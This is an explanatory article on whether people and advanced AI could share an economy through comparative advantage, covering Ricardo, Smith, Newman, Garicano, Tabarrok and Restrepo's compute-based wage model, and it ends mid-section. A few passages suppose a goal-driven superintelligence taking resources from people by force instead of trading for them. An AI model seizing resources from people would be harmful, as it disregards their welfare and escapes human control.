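# Human and AI coexistence through comparative advantage and differing preferences

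## Comparative advantage and the idea of sharing an economy with AI

Coexistence through comparative advantage is the idea that people and advanced AI could share one economy by specialising. AI systems would do most of the work. People would do the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest, or those that buyers want a human to do, and would spend more time on leisure, art and each other. The idea takes its name from a theorem about foreign trade that economists have taught since the nineteenth century. It is appealing because the theorem still applies when one side is better at everything.

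Three claims support the idea that people and AI can share an economy. First, people and AI systems differ in relative ability, so dividing the work between them can raise total output even where the AI is better at every task. Second, buyers may care who provides a service, and may pay for a human singer or nurse even when a machine could do the job equally well. Third, workers may differ in how they value work against free time, so that many would gladly leave most of the work to machines. Each claim can fail without the others failing. Differences in relative ability matter even if no buyer cares who made the product. Buyers' preference for human providers could also keep people employed at tasks where they have no comparative advantage. A preference for leisure, however, does little to help people who have no income.

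### Ricardo's theorem and its vocabulary

A producer has an absolute advantage in something if it can produce more of it than another producer with the same time or resources. It has a comparative advantage if it can produce the thing at a lower opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it gives up to produce it. A May 2026 Econlib essay illustrates the difference with a master weaver in Lancashire in the 1800s, who did every job in the workshop faster and better than the apprentice. The apprentice still wound the bobbins, because each hour the master spent winding would have been an hour not spent weaving.

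Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) illustrates comparative advantage with two countries and two goods. In England, a certain quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the cloth takes 90 men and the wine 80. Portugal needs less labour for both, but the labour that makes one unit of wine could have made 1.2 units of cloth in England and only about 0.9 in Portugal. If the countries swap wine for cloth one for one, England gets for 100 men's work the wine that would have taken 120 at home, and Portugal gets for 80 men's work the cloth that would have taken 90. The gains from trade are what each party has after specialising and exchanging, beyond what it could have had alone. *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff, 2007) reports that economists have since extended the model to many countries and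 a continuum of goods.

The same argument can be applied to AI, with a data centre in Portugal's place. The most important case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into any kind of useful work. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI, measured in operations per second. Restrepo distinguishes what AGI makes feasible from what is worth doing. If compute is finite, it can be better to leave a task to people and use the computers for something else, even though the computers could do the task. The reason is opportunity cost, which applies to compute here as it did to the master weaver's time.

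### Reports and songs

Invented numbers show how much the theorem delivers. Suppose an AI and a person can each make reports or songs.

| | Reports in an hour | Songs in an hour | Opportunity cost of one song |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 reports |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 report |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods, but the person has a comparative advantage in songs. At an exchange rate of 3 reports per song, the person spends an hour on a song and trades it for 3 reports, instead of writing 1 report in that hour. The AI gives up 3 reports for the song, instead of the 5 it would forgo by making the song itself. Each ends up 2 reports better off. Any rate between 1 and 5 reports per song would benefit both.

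Comparative advantage does not determine the price, or how the two sides divide the benefits, as the Econlib essay notes. That depends on market conditions. In a footnote correcting a common misreading of Ricardo, Restrepo points out that the theorem does not require both sides to specialise completely. A very large country keeps making both goods, and its own costs then fix their relative price. Similarly, an AI sector big enough to keep writing some songs itself would set the price of a song at 5 reports. Five reports is also the marginal product of the person's hour (the extra output from one more unit of an input), because each human song frees enough AI time for five reports. In a competitive market, pay equals marginal product. A single AI buyer facing many interchangeable songwriters could push the price down towards 1. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni,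 2026) derives a similar result in a bargaining model. When several identical human groups can supply what the AI needs, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal.

So the person can earn at most the equivalent of 5 reports an hour, while the AI makes 100. If food and rent cost the equivalent of 6 reports for each hour worked, the person cannot live on the wage, even though the theorem holds and the trade benefits both sides.

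The ceiling of 5 depends on the AI's own trade-off between the two goods, so faster AI does not necessarily raise it. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both tasks, it produces 1,000 reports an hour, but the person's ceiling stays at 5. If only its report-writing improves, from 100 reports an hour to 400, the ceiling rises to 20. If only its songwriting improves, from 20 songs an hour to 50, the ceiling falls to 2. Progress in AI can therefore raise or lower human pay, depending on which tasks it speeds up. If the AI's songwriting alone reaches 100 songs an hour, its trade-off is the same as the person's and neither gains from trade. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) writes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something. That is true only if the trade-offs differ, though in practice they nearly always will.

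Several writers have argued that comparative advantage does not guarantee people's living standards. The essay *On comparative advantage and AGI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but not what anyone earns. It notes that around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, and about a billion cannot afford a healthy diet, although Ricardo's theorem applies to them as much as to anyone. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people can all remain in work while the labour market gets structurally worse for them. In Mohseni's formal account, comparative advantage means only that people add something to what the AI produces. For exchange alone to keep people as well off as they were before AI, the fraction of the AI's output that depends on them must exceed the share of all resources they need to regain their old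 standard of living.

The ceiling of 5 assumes that listeners don't care who wrote a song. If some listeners want songs written by people, the AI can't supply them however fast it works, and the price can rise to whatever those listeners will pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* lists entertainment, professional sport and companionship as possible examples of work where people prefer humans, but warns that no economic law guarantees enough such jobs for everyone who wants one. Restrepo is more doubtful. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if a system as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any hour, and he suspects that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch.

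The person can take the gain as leisure. Someone content with one report an hour can now earn it in twenty minutes of songwriting and take the other forty minutes off. But someone who values an hour of leisure at more than 5 reports will not work at all, and needs an income other than wages.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem takes the supply of each producer as fixed. *Ricardian Model Assumptions*, a section of an online textbook, treats each country's quantity of labour as set outside the model, and the textbook also assumes that workers do not cross the border for higher wages. Ricardo recognised how much depended on this, writing that if capital and labour could move freely, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if the wine and the cloth were both made in Portugal. He thought English capital stayed at home because its owners feared for its safety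 abroad and were reluctant to leave their own country. Neither consideration applies to a landowner choosing between a farm and a data centre on the same site. If the land and energy that support a person for an hour could instead run the AI for an hour, they would yield 20 songs instead of 1, and absolute advantage would be the relevant comparison. Smith's argument that people could keep well-paid jobs relies on a limit that constrains AI but not people, such as a shortage of compute.

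Trade is also worthwhile only if arranging it uses up less than the gain. The usual model moves goods at no cost, and the textbook notes that its main results can survive some transport costs. They survive if those costs are small compared with the gain, which is a demanding condition when one party is very fast. The whole gain in the example is 4 reports per song, which the AI can write in 2.4 minutes. If explaining the job to a person and checking the result takes more than 2.4 minutes of AI time per song, no price makes the deal worthwhile for both. For an AI ten times faster at both tasks, the limit falls to about 14 seconds, and a person may not listen or read any faster than before.

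Ricardo's account of trade also assumes that nobody can simply take the merchants' goods. A post titled *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates why this matters with a person who needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for the hamburger and 20 for the video. Both gain if the person trades one video for two hamburgers, but the AI could make 500 videos with the energy the person uses to make one. Trade theory describes what the AI will do if the person's energy is already safe from it, but doesn't explain why that energy would be safe.

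The last assumption is that each side could go on as before if it declined to trade, since the theorem compares trading with being left alone. Mohseni distinguishes the no-interaction baseline, which is what a party would have if the other did not exist, from the disagreement point, which is what it would have if the two failed to reach an agreement. Bargaining protects only the disagreement point, which a powerful party can lower for the other. Suppose the growth of AI makes land and power so expensive that a person working alone produces a fifth of what they used to, 0.2 reports or 0.2 songs an hour. Selling songs at 3 reports each now brings in 0.6 reports an hour. The person accepts because this is three times what they could make without trading, but it is still less than the 1 report an hour they made before the AI arrived. The AI, or whoever runs it, can cause this loss without war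 or theft, just by outbidding people for things they need.

### AI as property and AI as a trading party

The example assumes that the AI can keep the 2 reports it gains on each song. Whether it can depends on which of two quite different situations applies.

In one case, AI is equipment that people own. The songwriter then trades with the AI's owner, who receives the AI's side of the gain as profit. The question becomes how the gains are distributed among people, which the simplest trade models leave out. *Assumptions behind the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, a university teaching slide, says the theory sets aside effects on income distribution within a country. Suranovic, in *Ricardian Model Highlights*, notes that everyone could gain in Ricardo's model, while most models of trade have losers as well as winners. Owning a share of the AI can matter more than wages. A person with a one-twentieth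 stake in the AI of the example receives 5 reports for every hour it runs, as much as the highest wage the songwriter could earn. Optimists about human work often rely on this case. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things that people can produce. Smith states that his argument assumes human ownership, with all the profits flowing to people, and he lists the end of that arrangement among his worries.

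In the other situation, the AI is an agent that owns property and trades for its own purposes. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), models a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. This AI gives no weight to human welfare, wants zinc for paperclips, and can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to create a version of this situation deliberately. In Mohseni's summary, they would give AIs the right to make contracts and hold property so that AIs and people could trade repeatedly, but would exclude the most capable systems, which may need nothing from anyone.

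Economic vocabulary makes it easy to confuse AI as equipment with AI as an agent that has its own goals. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, complains that the words "labor" and "capital" carry assumptions that AGI would break. Something that can found companies and learn new skills on its own is very different from a machine such as a loom, even if someone owns it. The difference affects demand as well as bargaining. Human owners who grow rich will presumably spend some of the money on other people. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes grants that AIs are unlikely to want films or fast cars, but argues that they could want to carry out ambitious projects, from curing cancer to building galaxy-scale paperclip factories. An AI with such goals would buy a lot, but possibly nothing that people sell. Smith's premise that the profits reach people therefore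 offers no reassurance about Thompson's superintelligence. Equipment with no goals of its own, on the other hand, doesn't choose between buying and stealing. In that case, as Mohseni notes, people bargain with whoever controls the machines, and the outcome for everyone else depends on how much those controllers care about them.

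## Why people might keep jobs when AI is better at everything

Noah Smith first published *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in March 2024, in reply to technologists who expected AI to put large numbers of people out of work. His argument concerns AI that people own. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024.

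Smith starts from the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one because his own time is limited. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit that holds back one producer but not the other. He thinks the limit for AI is compute. The world has only a certain amount of it at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none.

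### The doctor and the engineer

In Smith's example, one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000. The human doctor has no alternative nearly that valuable, so she sees the patient and the AI does the engineering.

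A human clinician can charge up to $200, what an appointment is worth to the patient. An AI would need a fifth of a unit of compute to provide the same care, which could instead produce $400 worth of engineering, so the AI's owner has no reason to undercut the clinician.

Smith also argues that if AI raised output per person to $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment or $300 for a haircut. His conclusion that these jobs would be high-paying depends on this claim, which does not follow from comparative advantage. The claim holds only if the doctor's patients are rich and nobody can offer them equally good care for less.

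### Is compute scarce?

The $2,000 of engineering is a cost of seeing the patient only if nobody can get another unit of compute for less. Suppose a company can build and run an extra unit for $50 (an invented figure). It can leave the first unit in engineering and use the new one for medicine, producing $1,000 of care for $50. Matching the human doctor's appointment takes a fifth of a unit, so it costs $10. If she charges more than that, the patient can get the same care from the AI for less.

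Her pay at other prices of compute follows in the same way:

| Price of a unit of compute | AI's cost of matching her appointment | Most she can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $250 | $50 | $50 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

When compute costs more than $1,000 a unit, the value of the appointment to the patient limits her pay, and below that the price of compute limits it. She has a comparative advantage in medicine in every row of the table, so Smith's reasoning about who should do which job always holds, but his conclusion about pay holds only near the top.

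The doctor's prospects depend on how much one more unit of compute costs. Compute is finite, as Smith says, but finite things can still be cheap, as shoes are. Some of Smith's readers made a version of this objection, saying he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that no amount of abundance could defeat his argument, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI. The extra demand raises the value of AI's best uses, and therefore the cost of diverting it to anything else.

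This reply is weakest where it infers a higher price from higher demand, because that inference holds only if producers cannot expand supply to match. Steven Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, contrasts two regularities from economic history. When the number of workers grows, people find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value in the long run. When demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may rise at first, but producers eventually learn to make it more cheaply. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product, so the two regularities give opposite predictions about what its labour will cost.

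The Econlib essay agrees with Smith about scarcity. It calculates that shrinking transistors to the width of a single carbon atom would improve their density only about 140-fold, which is less than the fall in costs over the past two years. But a fall that large in two years cannot have come mainly from denser transistors, so a limit on density does not show how far the price of compute can fall. Even a 140-fold fall would ruin Smith's doctor. If the price of a unit fell from $2,000 to about $14, the most she could charge would be less than $3.

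The essay also argues that demand for compute grows faster than its unit cost falls. Even if that is true, it may not help her, because her pay depends on the price of each unit and not on total spending. If the price falls from $2,000 to $50 while the number of units bought rises from 1 million to 100 million, total spending rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, but she can charge only $10.

Smith's evidence that compute is scarce is Rock's Law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen in the same way, so he infers that something other than energy makes compute hard to produce. However, compute can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. If a new factory costs twice as much as the old one but produces four times as much compute, each unit costs half as much as before.

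### Newman's exchange with Smith

In March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman argued with Smith by email about the long run. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman accepts that compute is limited at any given moment, but asks why an owner who cared only about increasing wealth would not put every spare resource into "fabs fabs fabs" (chip factories), solar panels and mining robots. Materials that maintain houses could go into robots, and farmland could become a solar farm. On this view, the highest opportunity cost is that of not building more AI, and employing people incurs it because workers need food and housing, which take resources that could go into AI.

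Newman also doubted that Rock's Law would stop the expansion. He suggested that the world economy could keep building factories, and could fall back on the previous generation if the newest became too expensive. Smith agreed. He said he did not know whether investment could keep expanding the capacity to turn energy into compute, and that it depended on technology. He said that people who wanted to prevent this expansion could limit the electricity that goes to data centres. Another option was to nationalise natural resources and distribute the proceeds to the public, on the model of the Alaska Permanent Fund.

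The two ended up agreeing that the outcome depends on limits to AI production and on redistribution. If a natural or legal limit restricts how far resources can go into making more AI, there should be plenty of work for people. Without a limit, people might lack jobs, but redistributing wealth could mean they did not need them. With neither a limit nor redistribution, a large part of the population could become destitute. Smith added that this last outcome also requires AI to replace human skills across the board. Newman said he did not expect any serious natural limit. They no longer disagreed about comparative advantage, and the remaining question was the factual one of how far the production of AI can expand.

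Smith stresses the same condition in the introduction to his 2026 repost. He says he had claimed only that well-paid jobs were possible, and that one reason to expect them would be a limit on AI that does not apply to people. His two examples are a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use, both of which he says amount to restricting data centres. Well-paid jobs may therefore depend on legislation. He now invites readers to see the post as an argument for some such restriction, though perhaps not the hard cap that Bernie Sanders advocates.

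### When computers stand idle

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano puts the scarcity premise into a formal model. He treats all work as solving problems and assumes that only a certain number of problems are available in each period. In the case Smith describes, there are more problems than the available compute can handle, so compute has a positive price and people earn money by saving some of it.

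If there is more compute than there are problems, and the AI can work without human help, some computers sit idle and the price of compute falls to zero. Everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. People who know more keep working on the problems it cannot solve, but if AI is better at everything, there are no such people. The income goes to whoever owns the rights to the problems. This contradicts Smith's claim that abundance can never matter. Using an otherwise idle computer to treat a patient takes it away from no other work, so the AI's opportunity cost is zero.

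The result is very different if every job still needs a person, whether for judgement, accountability or a physical act. Human time is then the bottleneck, and all the income goes to labour. Garicano gives the example of radiology, where demand for radiologists and their wages have reached record highs since Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them. This happened even though AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017. Garicano attributes it to legal liability and the variety of real cases, which keep a person involved every time. Radiology supports the view that people do well when AI cannot work alone, which is a different claim from Smith's.

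Garicano also considers what happens if firms can create new problems for AI to solve. Each task has what he calls a packaging cost, which includes specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If this cost is below the value the AI produces, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, and the price of compute settles at that value minus the packaging cost. For example, if the AI produces $100 of value on a task, the compute earns $40 when packaging costs $60 and $1 when packaging costs $99. Wages are positive in both cases, but the model does not show that they are high. It also takes the amount of compute as given, whereas Newman's factories would keep adding to it.

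### Wages that fall until people are worth hiring

A more general defence of human work comes from price theory. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, starts with a rule for deciding who does a given task *j*. Let *w* be the wage and *c* the price of a unit of compute, and let *L(j)* and *A(j)* be what a worker and a unit of compute can each produce at that task. Employers use the worker if

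*w / L(j) < c / A(j)*,

that is, if human labour is cheaper per unit of output. For Smith's doctor, *L* is $200 and *A* is $1,000, so her wage has to be below a fifth of the price of compute. At $50 a unit that gives $10, as in the table.

If AI improves at every task while *w* and *c* stay the same, the rule eventually assigns everything to AI. Hendrickson replies that wages and the price of compute will change. Better AI increases the demand for compute and reduces the demand for labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are the cheaper option for some tasks. Running more AI agents takes more compute, which pushes its price up further. He also expects the number of tasks to grow. In a richer economy, people specialise more narrowly and invent new products, and cheap labour gives them a reason to look for new uses for it.

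This is a good argument that some work will remain for people, at least while compute has a positive price. But it depends on their wages falling relative to the price of compute. If factories can keep supplying compute at $50 a unit, *c* cannot stay above $50 for long, so almost all the adjustment has to come from wages. The rule doesn't stop wages from falling below subsistence, the pay that just covers what a person needs to stay alive. Hendrickson concedes that comparative advantage is little comfort if everyone lives at subsistence. He therefore compares the returns firms can earn from automating work with those from creating new labour-intensive tasks.

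### People and AI as imperfect substitutes

In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that there are good reasons to expect high wages as well as jobs. He points out that the labour share, the fraction of total income paid for human work, has stayed at around 50–60% for at least 200 years, even though machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. He adds that low-skilled workers' incomes rose over the past three centuries, even as population growth, cities and better transport brought them into competition with tens or hundreds of millions of more capable people. Someone who could teach at a university gives up a lot by working on an assembly line, which leaves that job to others.

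Unlike AI, the more capable competitors in Tabarrok's history were people, who take about two decades to raise and need as much food as anyone else, so nobody could produce more of them at will. One commenter on the post objects that AI could make human labour worthless without being free, as long as it is easy to scale up and cheaper than keeping a person alive.

Many readers asked Tabarrok why people would fare better than horses, whose numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he answers that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. Perfect substitutes replace each other at the same rate in every task, so an AI that did the work of ten software engineers would also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. An AI worth 1,000 engineers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, even though it is better at both jobs. Engines fit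 the definition of a perfect substitute for horses because, he says, they were about 100 times better at everything horses did.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. It is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok cites estimates of just under 2 between more and less skilled workers, and thinks AI is unlikely to be a closer substitute for people than people are for each other. If the elasticity stayed at 2 however much AI there was, the standard formula would imply that a hundredfold increase in AI labour would raise human pay up to tenfold.

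Smith's doctor shows why the elasticity might not stay at 2. Suppose she could also produce $20 of value an hour as an engineer (another invented figure). One unit of compute is then worth five hours of her work in medicine and 100 in engineering, so she and the AI are imperfect substitutes across the two jobs. Because her disadvantage is smaller in medicine, she can earn up to $10 an hour there but only 50 cents in engineering when compute costs $50 a unit. But once compute is cheap enough for AI to practise medicine too, each unit replaces five hours of her work at a constant rate. The two are then perfect substitutes within medicine, and further growth in AI does not raise her pay as the formula predicts. Smith cites a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

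Tabarrok accepts that specialising alongside AI lets people produce more without guaranteeing that they earn more, because prices can fall faster than output rises. If a worker makes three times as much but the price drops by four-fifths, her income falls by 40%. Besides substitution, his case relies on three things that he expects to outweigh this effect: better technology, more capital for each worker, and spending by the people who own the AI. Farmers still make a living although food has become cheap, because they, unlike horses, can use tractors. He describes the argument as plausible and supported by history, but not as a mathematical deduction. He says it would be in doubt if AI's intelligence stagnated while robotics advanced. His worst case is fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence, which would replace many workers but do little to raise incomes or speed up other technology.

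### The costs of employing people

In the argument so far, the doctor can always find patients if she charges little enough. Newman (2024), in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, gives reasons why a low wage might not be enough.

The first is mistakes. Most jobs use something valuable, such as a delivery van or a patient's body, and Newman doubts that anyone would entrust it to a person if an AI could get a better result. Suppose the human doctor's errors cost patients $50 more per appointment, on average, than the AI's. With compute at $2,000 a unit, she is still worth hiring at up to $150 an appointment. With compute at $50 a unit, the AI charges $10, and the patient is better off paying that than seeing her for free.

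Hiring a person also involves finding the right one, agreeing a price and explaining the job, which Newman thinks will often take longer than having an AI do the job. If an AI does this work, the cost depends on the price of compute. Suppose briefing the doctor and checking her decisions takes a tenth of a unit of compute. At $50 a unit, this costs $5 and leaves her at most $5. At $2,000 a unit, it costs $200, the full value of the appointment, and leaves her nothing. She can earn the most, $100, when compute costs $1,000 a unit. If briefing and checking take a fifth of a unit, she earns nothing at any compute price, because the AI could use that compute to provide the same $200 of care itself.

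A commenter on Newman's post replied that people would be hired despite these drawbacks because AI would be too valuable elsewhere. If compute is scarce, that is a fair answer to the point about mistakes but a poor one to the point about supervision, since scarce compute makes supervision by AI more expensive. Jobs that need little AI supervision are therefore more likely to survive. For example, a doctor who deals directly with her patients needs much less of it than someone doing one step of a process that AI otherwise runs.

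Newman's remaining objection is that jobs may change too quickly for people to keep up. Smith has the same worry. He imagines AI taking over medicine, then human doctors becoming worthwhile again a decade later because demand for AI has risen elsewhere. By then, medical schools would have withered. Newman complains that Smith acknowledges this problem without letting it affect his main conclusion. If owners are building AI as fast as they can, Newman expects rapid change, and a worker may have to retrain before earning much from the last round of training.

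## What sets human pay when computers can do all work

Smith and Newman could not resolve how far the supply of compute can grow. Restrepo assumes that it grows without limit and that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work. He concludes that each worker's pay would then settle at or below the value of the compute needed to replace them. Under his assumptions, workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, but their share of total income would shrink towards zero.

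### Work done by people or by compute

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes the amount done as

*X = L + Q/α*,

where *L* is the number of people doing it and *Q* is the compute assigned to it. Each person does one unit of work, and *α* is the compute it takes to match that person. If *α* is 50, then 50 units of compute replace one worker. For work that no computer can yet do, *α* is infinite, and AGI means that *α* has become finite for everything. To cover physical jobs, he lets *Q* stand for energy as well as computation.

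All these kinds of work combine to produce the economy's output. Restrepo doesn't specify how they combine, but he assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. He also assumes competitive markets, so pay equals marginal product.

He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become infinitely valuable, for output to grow without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed while output grows without limit, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics. These examples are only illustrative, since the boundary depends on what people want in future and how they produce it.

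### A town that builds houses

An invented town illustrates the model. A house takes one unit of design and one unit of building, so both are bottlenecks. Each of the town's 100 people can do one unit of either job in a year. Without computers, 50 people design, 50 build, and the town produces 50 houses a year, or half a house per person. Now suppose AI can do both jobs, using 1 unit of compute for a unit of design and 3 for a unit of building.

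| Units of compute | Houses a year | Pay per person, in houses | Value of one more unit of compute, in houses | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 700 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 9,700 | 2,500 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3% |

At first the AI only designs, and people move from designing to building. At 100 units of compute, the AI does all the designing and all 100 people build. More designs would be useless without more building, so the AI then starts building too. With 700 units, it designs all 250 houses and builds 150 of them, while people build the other 100.

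AI eventually does some of every bottleneck job, although people may keep working alongside it. If people alone did such a job, the economy would have a fixed amount of that work and more and more of everything else. The job would become so valuable that moving compute into it would raise output.

This is consistent with Ricardo, because the AI sector is like a very large country that keeps making both goods and sets their relative price. People still specialise according to comparative advantage. In the town, people work as builders because a builder saves 3 units of compute and a designer saves only 1.

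Once the AI does both jobs, each house costs 4 units of compute, and each builder contributes as much as 3 units. The town's output is therefore (*Q* + 300)/4 houses. The general formula, if all work is bottleneck work, is

*Y = A(Q + H)*.

*Q* is now the economy's total compute, *H* is the compute that would replace everyone at the most compute-intensive work they can do, and *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. People add to output just as extra computers would. Many economic models of production before AGI multiply labour and machines together, so more machines make each worker more productive. In the town, by contrast, raising compute from 700 units to 9,700 produces ten times as many houses but leaves a builder's contribution at 0.75. If people also do supplementary work, the formula has a separate term for the value of that work, which does not grow with compute in the long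 run.

### The wage rule

A worker who competes with AI earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them at their most compute-intensive task. The builders earn 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 houses. They still earn a wage because the compute that could replace them has other uses.

Supplementary work that AI leaves to people pays less than this. Suppose the town also has singers who can do nothing else. A year of singing is worth half a house to the town, and an AI would need 5 units of compute to match it. Those 5 units could produce 1.25 houses, so nobody uses AI to sing, and a singer earns half a house a year. If singers became scarce enough to earn more than 1.25 houses, the town would start using AI to sing. A job therefore doesn't necessarily pay well just because AI isn't used to do it. Restrepo explains that such work stays with people because so many are already available to do it that their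 pay is too low to make automation worthwhile. In his model, the appeal of a human performer raises the cap on a singer's pay but doesn't remove it.

Better AI affects the builders much as it affected the songwriter. If the AI comes to need half as much compute for both designing and building, the builders' pay stays at 0.75. If it needs half as much only for designing, their pay rises to about 0.86. If it needs less only for building, 1 unit of compute instead of 3, their pay falls to 0.5.

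### How small the labour share can become

Dividing what people contribute by total output gives a ceiling on the labour share of

*H/(Q + H)*.

This is a ceiling because people in supplementary work earn less than the compute that could replace them. Restrepo estimates its size by measuring both people and computers in operations per second. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain, about 10^21 for all the world's computers at present, and up to 10^54 in the very long run. For 8 billion people, the ceilings are:

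| Total compute | Ceiling at 10^18 per person | Ceiling at 10^16 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10^28 | 44% | 0.8% |
| 10^30 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 10^54 | practically zero | practically zero |

Nobody knows how much compute an AI would need to do a person's hardest work, so the brain estimates serve as a proxy. An inefficient AI would need more compute, which would raise the ceiling. The formula applies only once AI does all the bottleneck work, so the top row does not describe today's economy.

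Restrepo's figures also give a rough idea of the timing. World compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and has grown about a thousandfold again since. Growing from 10^21 to 10^28 would take about 63 years at the earlier pace and about 42 at the later one.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the paper in a podcast episode, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, and both doubt that we can learn much about the next hundred years from results about the infinite future. Benzell thinks there is a more than 90% chance that the labour share falls from about 60% to perhaps 5–20% within a century of AGI. He puts the chance that it falls below 1% at less than 10%, because some payments can only go to a person. His example is a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a man of priestly descent. Fradkin replies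 that he can easily imagine a virtual priest collecting the money.

A few jobs of this kind would keep the labour share up only if one of them was a bottleneck. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace athletes, because human struggle and achievement are part of what makes sport valuable. But they also show that output can grow without limit even if AI never learns some jobs, as long as the jobs it can do are enough to sustain growth and the value of the others stays bounded. The labour share then still tends to zero. If only people could build houses in the town, output could never exceed 100 houses, and with plentiful compute nearly all the income would go to the builders.

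Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. In the town, the share drops from 100% to 3% while pay rises by half. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a model of AI and ageing populations, more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. At Tabarrok's figure of just under 2, the model has wages rising and the labour share falling.

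### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers, representative of the whole workforce, moved to a "no-AGI zone" and produced everything the old way. With constant returns to scale, they would make as much per person as before. The rest of the economy would lose what the group had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If those wages were below the old level, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets in the model already produce as much as possible, so wages must be at least as high as before. If ten people left the town, they would make 5 houses in the zone, while the town would lose 7.5.

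The proof is about total wages, so some groups can lose. Suppose 50 of the townspeople can only design, 50 can only build, and each earned half a house before AI. Once there is enough compute for the AI to do both jobs, a designer earns 0.25 houses and a builder 0.75. Total pay is still 50 houses, but designers have lost half their income.

The proof also requires labour and compute to be the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land or energy, it has to compete with AI for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he adds, total income from everything except compute, including rent on land, would still rise. That would not protect a worker who owns no land.

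In Benzell and Fradkin's discussion, Fradkin calls the breakaway argument "ridiculous", and Benzell objects that a powerful AI might use up the wood before people could make anything from it. Benzell also objects that the model's only capital is compute, so people never run short of tools or training. In reality, firms may stop investing in equipment for people if equipping AI is more profitable. If the town's toolmakers switched to making robots and each person could do only half as much work, wages could fall below their old level, and moving to the zone would not help. Even so, Benzell gives a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today, and Fradkin gives about 80%. Both figures are personal judgements rather than results from a model.

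Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, whereas today's workers already benefit from computers. Suppose the town has 700 units of compute but the AI can only design. Designs are then practically free, all 100 people build, and each earns a whole house. When the AI learns to build, pay drops to 0.75 houses. That is still more than the 0.5 people earned without computers, so Restrepo's result holds, but every worker earns a quarter less than before. The discussants cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have tended to fall when automation took over mainly the most expert parts of a job. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that pay no longer follows marginal product.

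### Gradual and abrupt transitions

Restrepo models two extreme paths to AGI, assuming that all work is bottleneck work and that more of one kind of work makes the other kinds more valuable. On the path where compute is the constraint, the method for automating a job exists before there is enough compute to make using it worthwhile. AI takes over each group's jobs one at a time, starting with those that need the least compute. Total wages rise throughout, but a group's pay slips while AI is taking over one of its jobs and people gradually move to their other work. Their pay then recovers.

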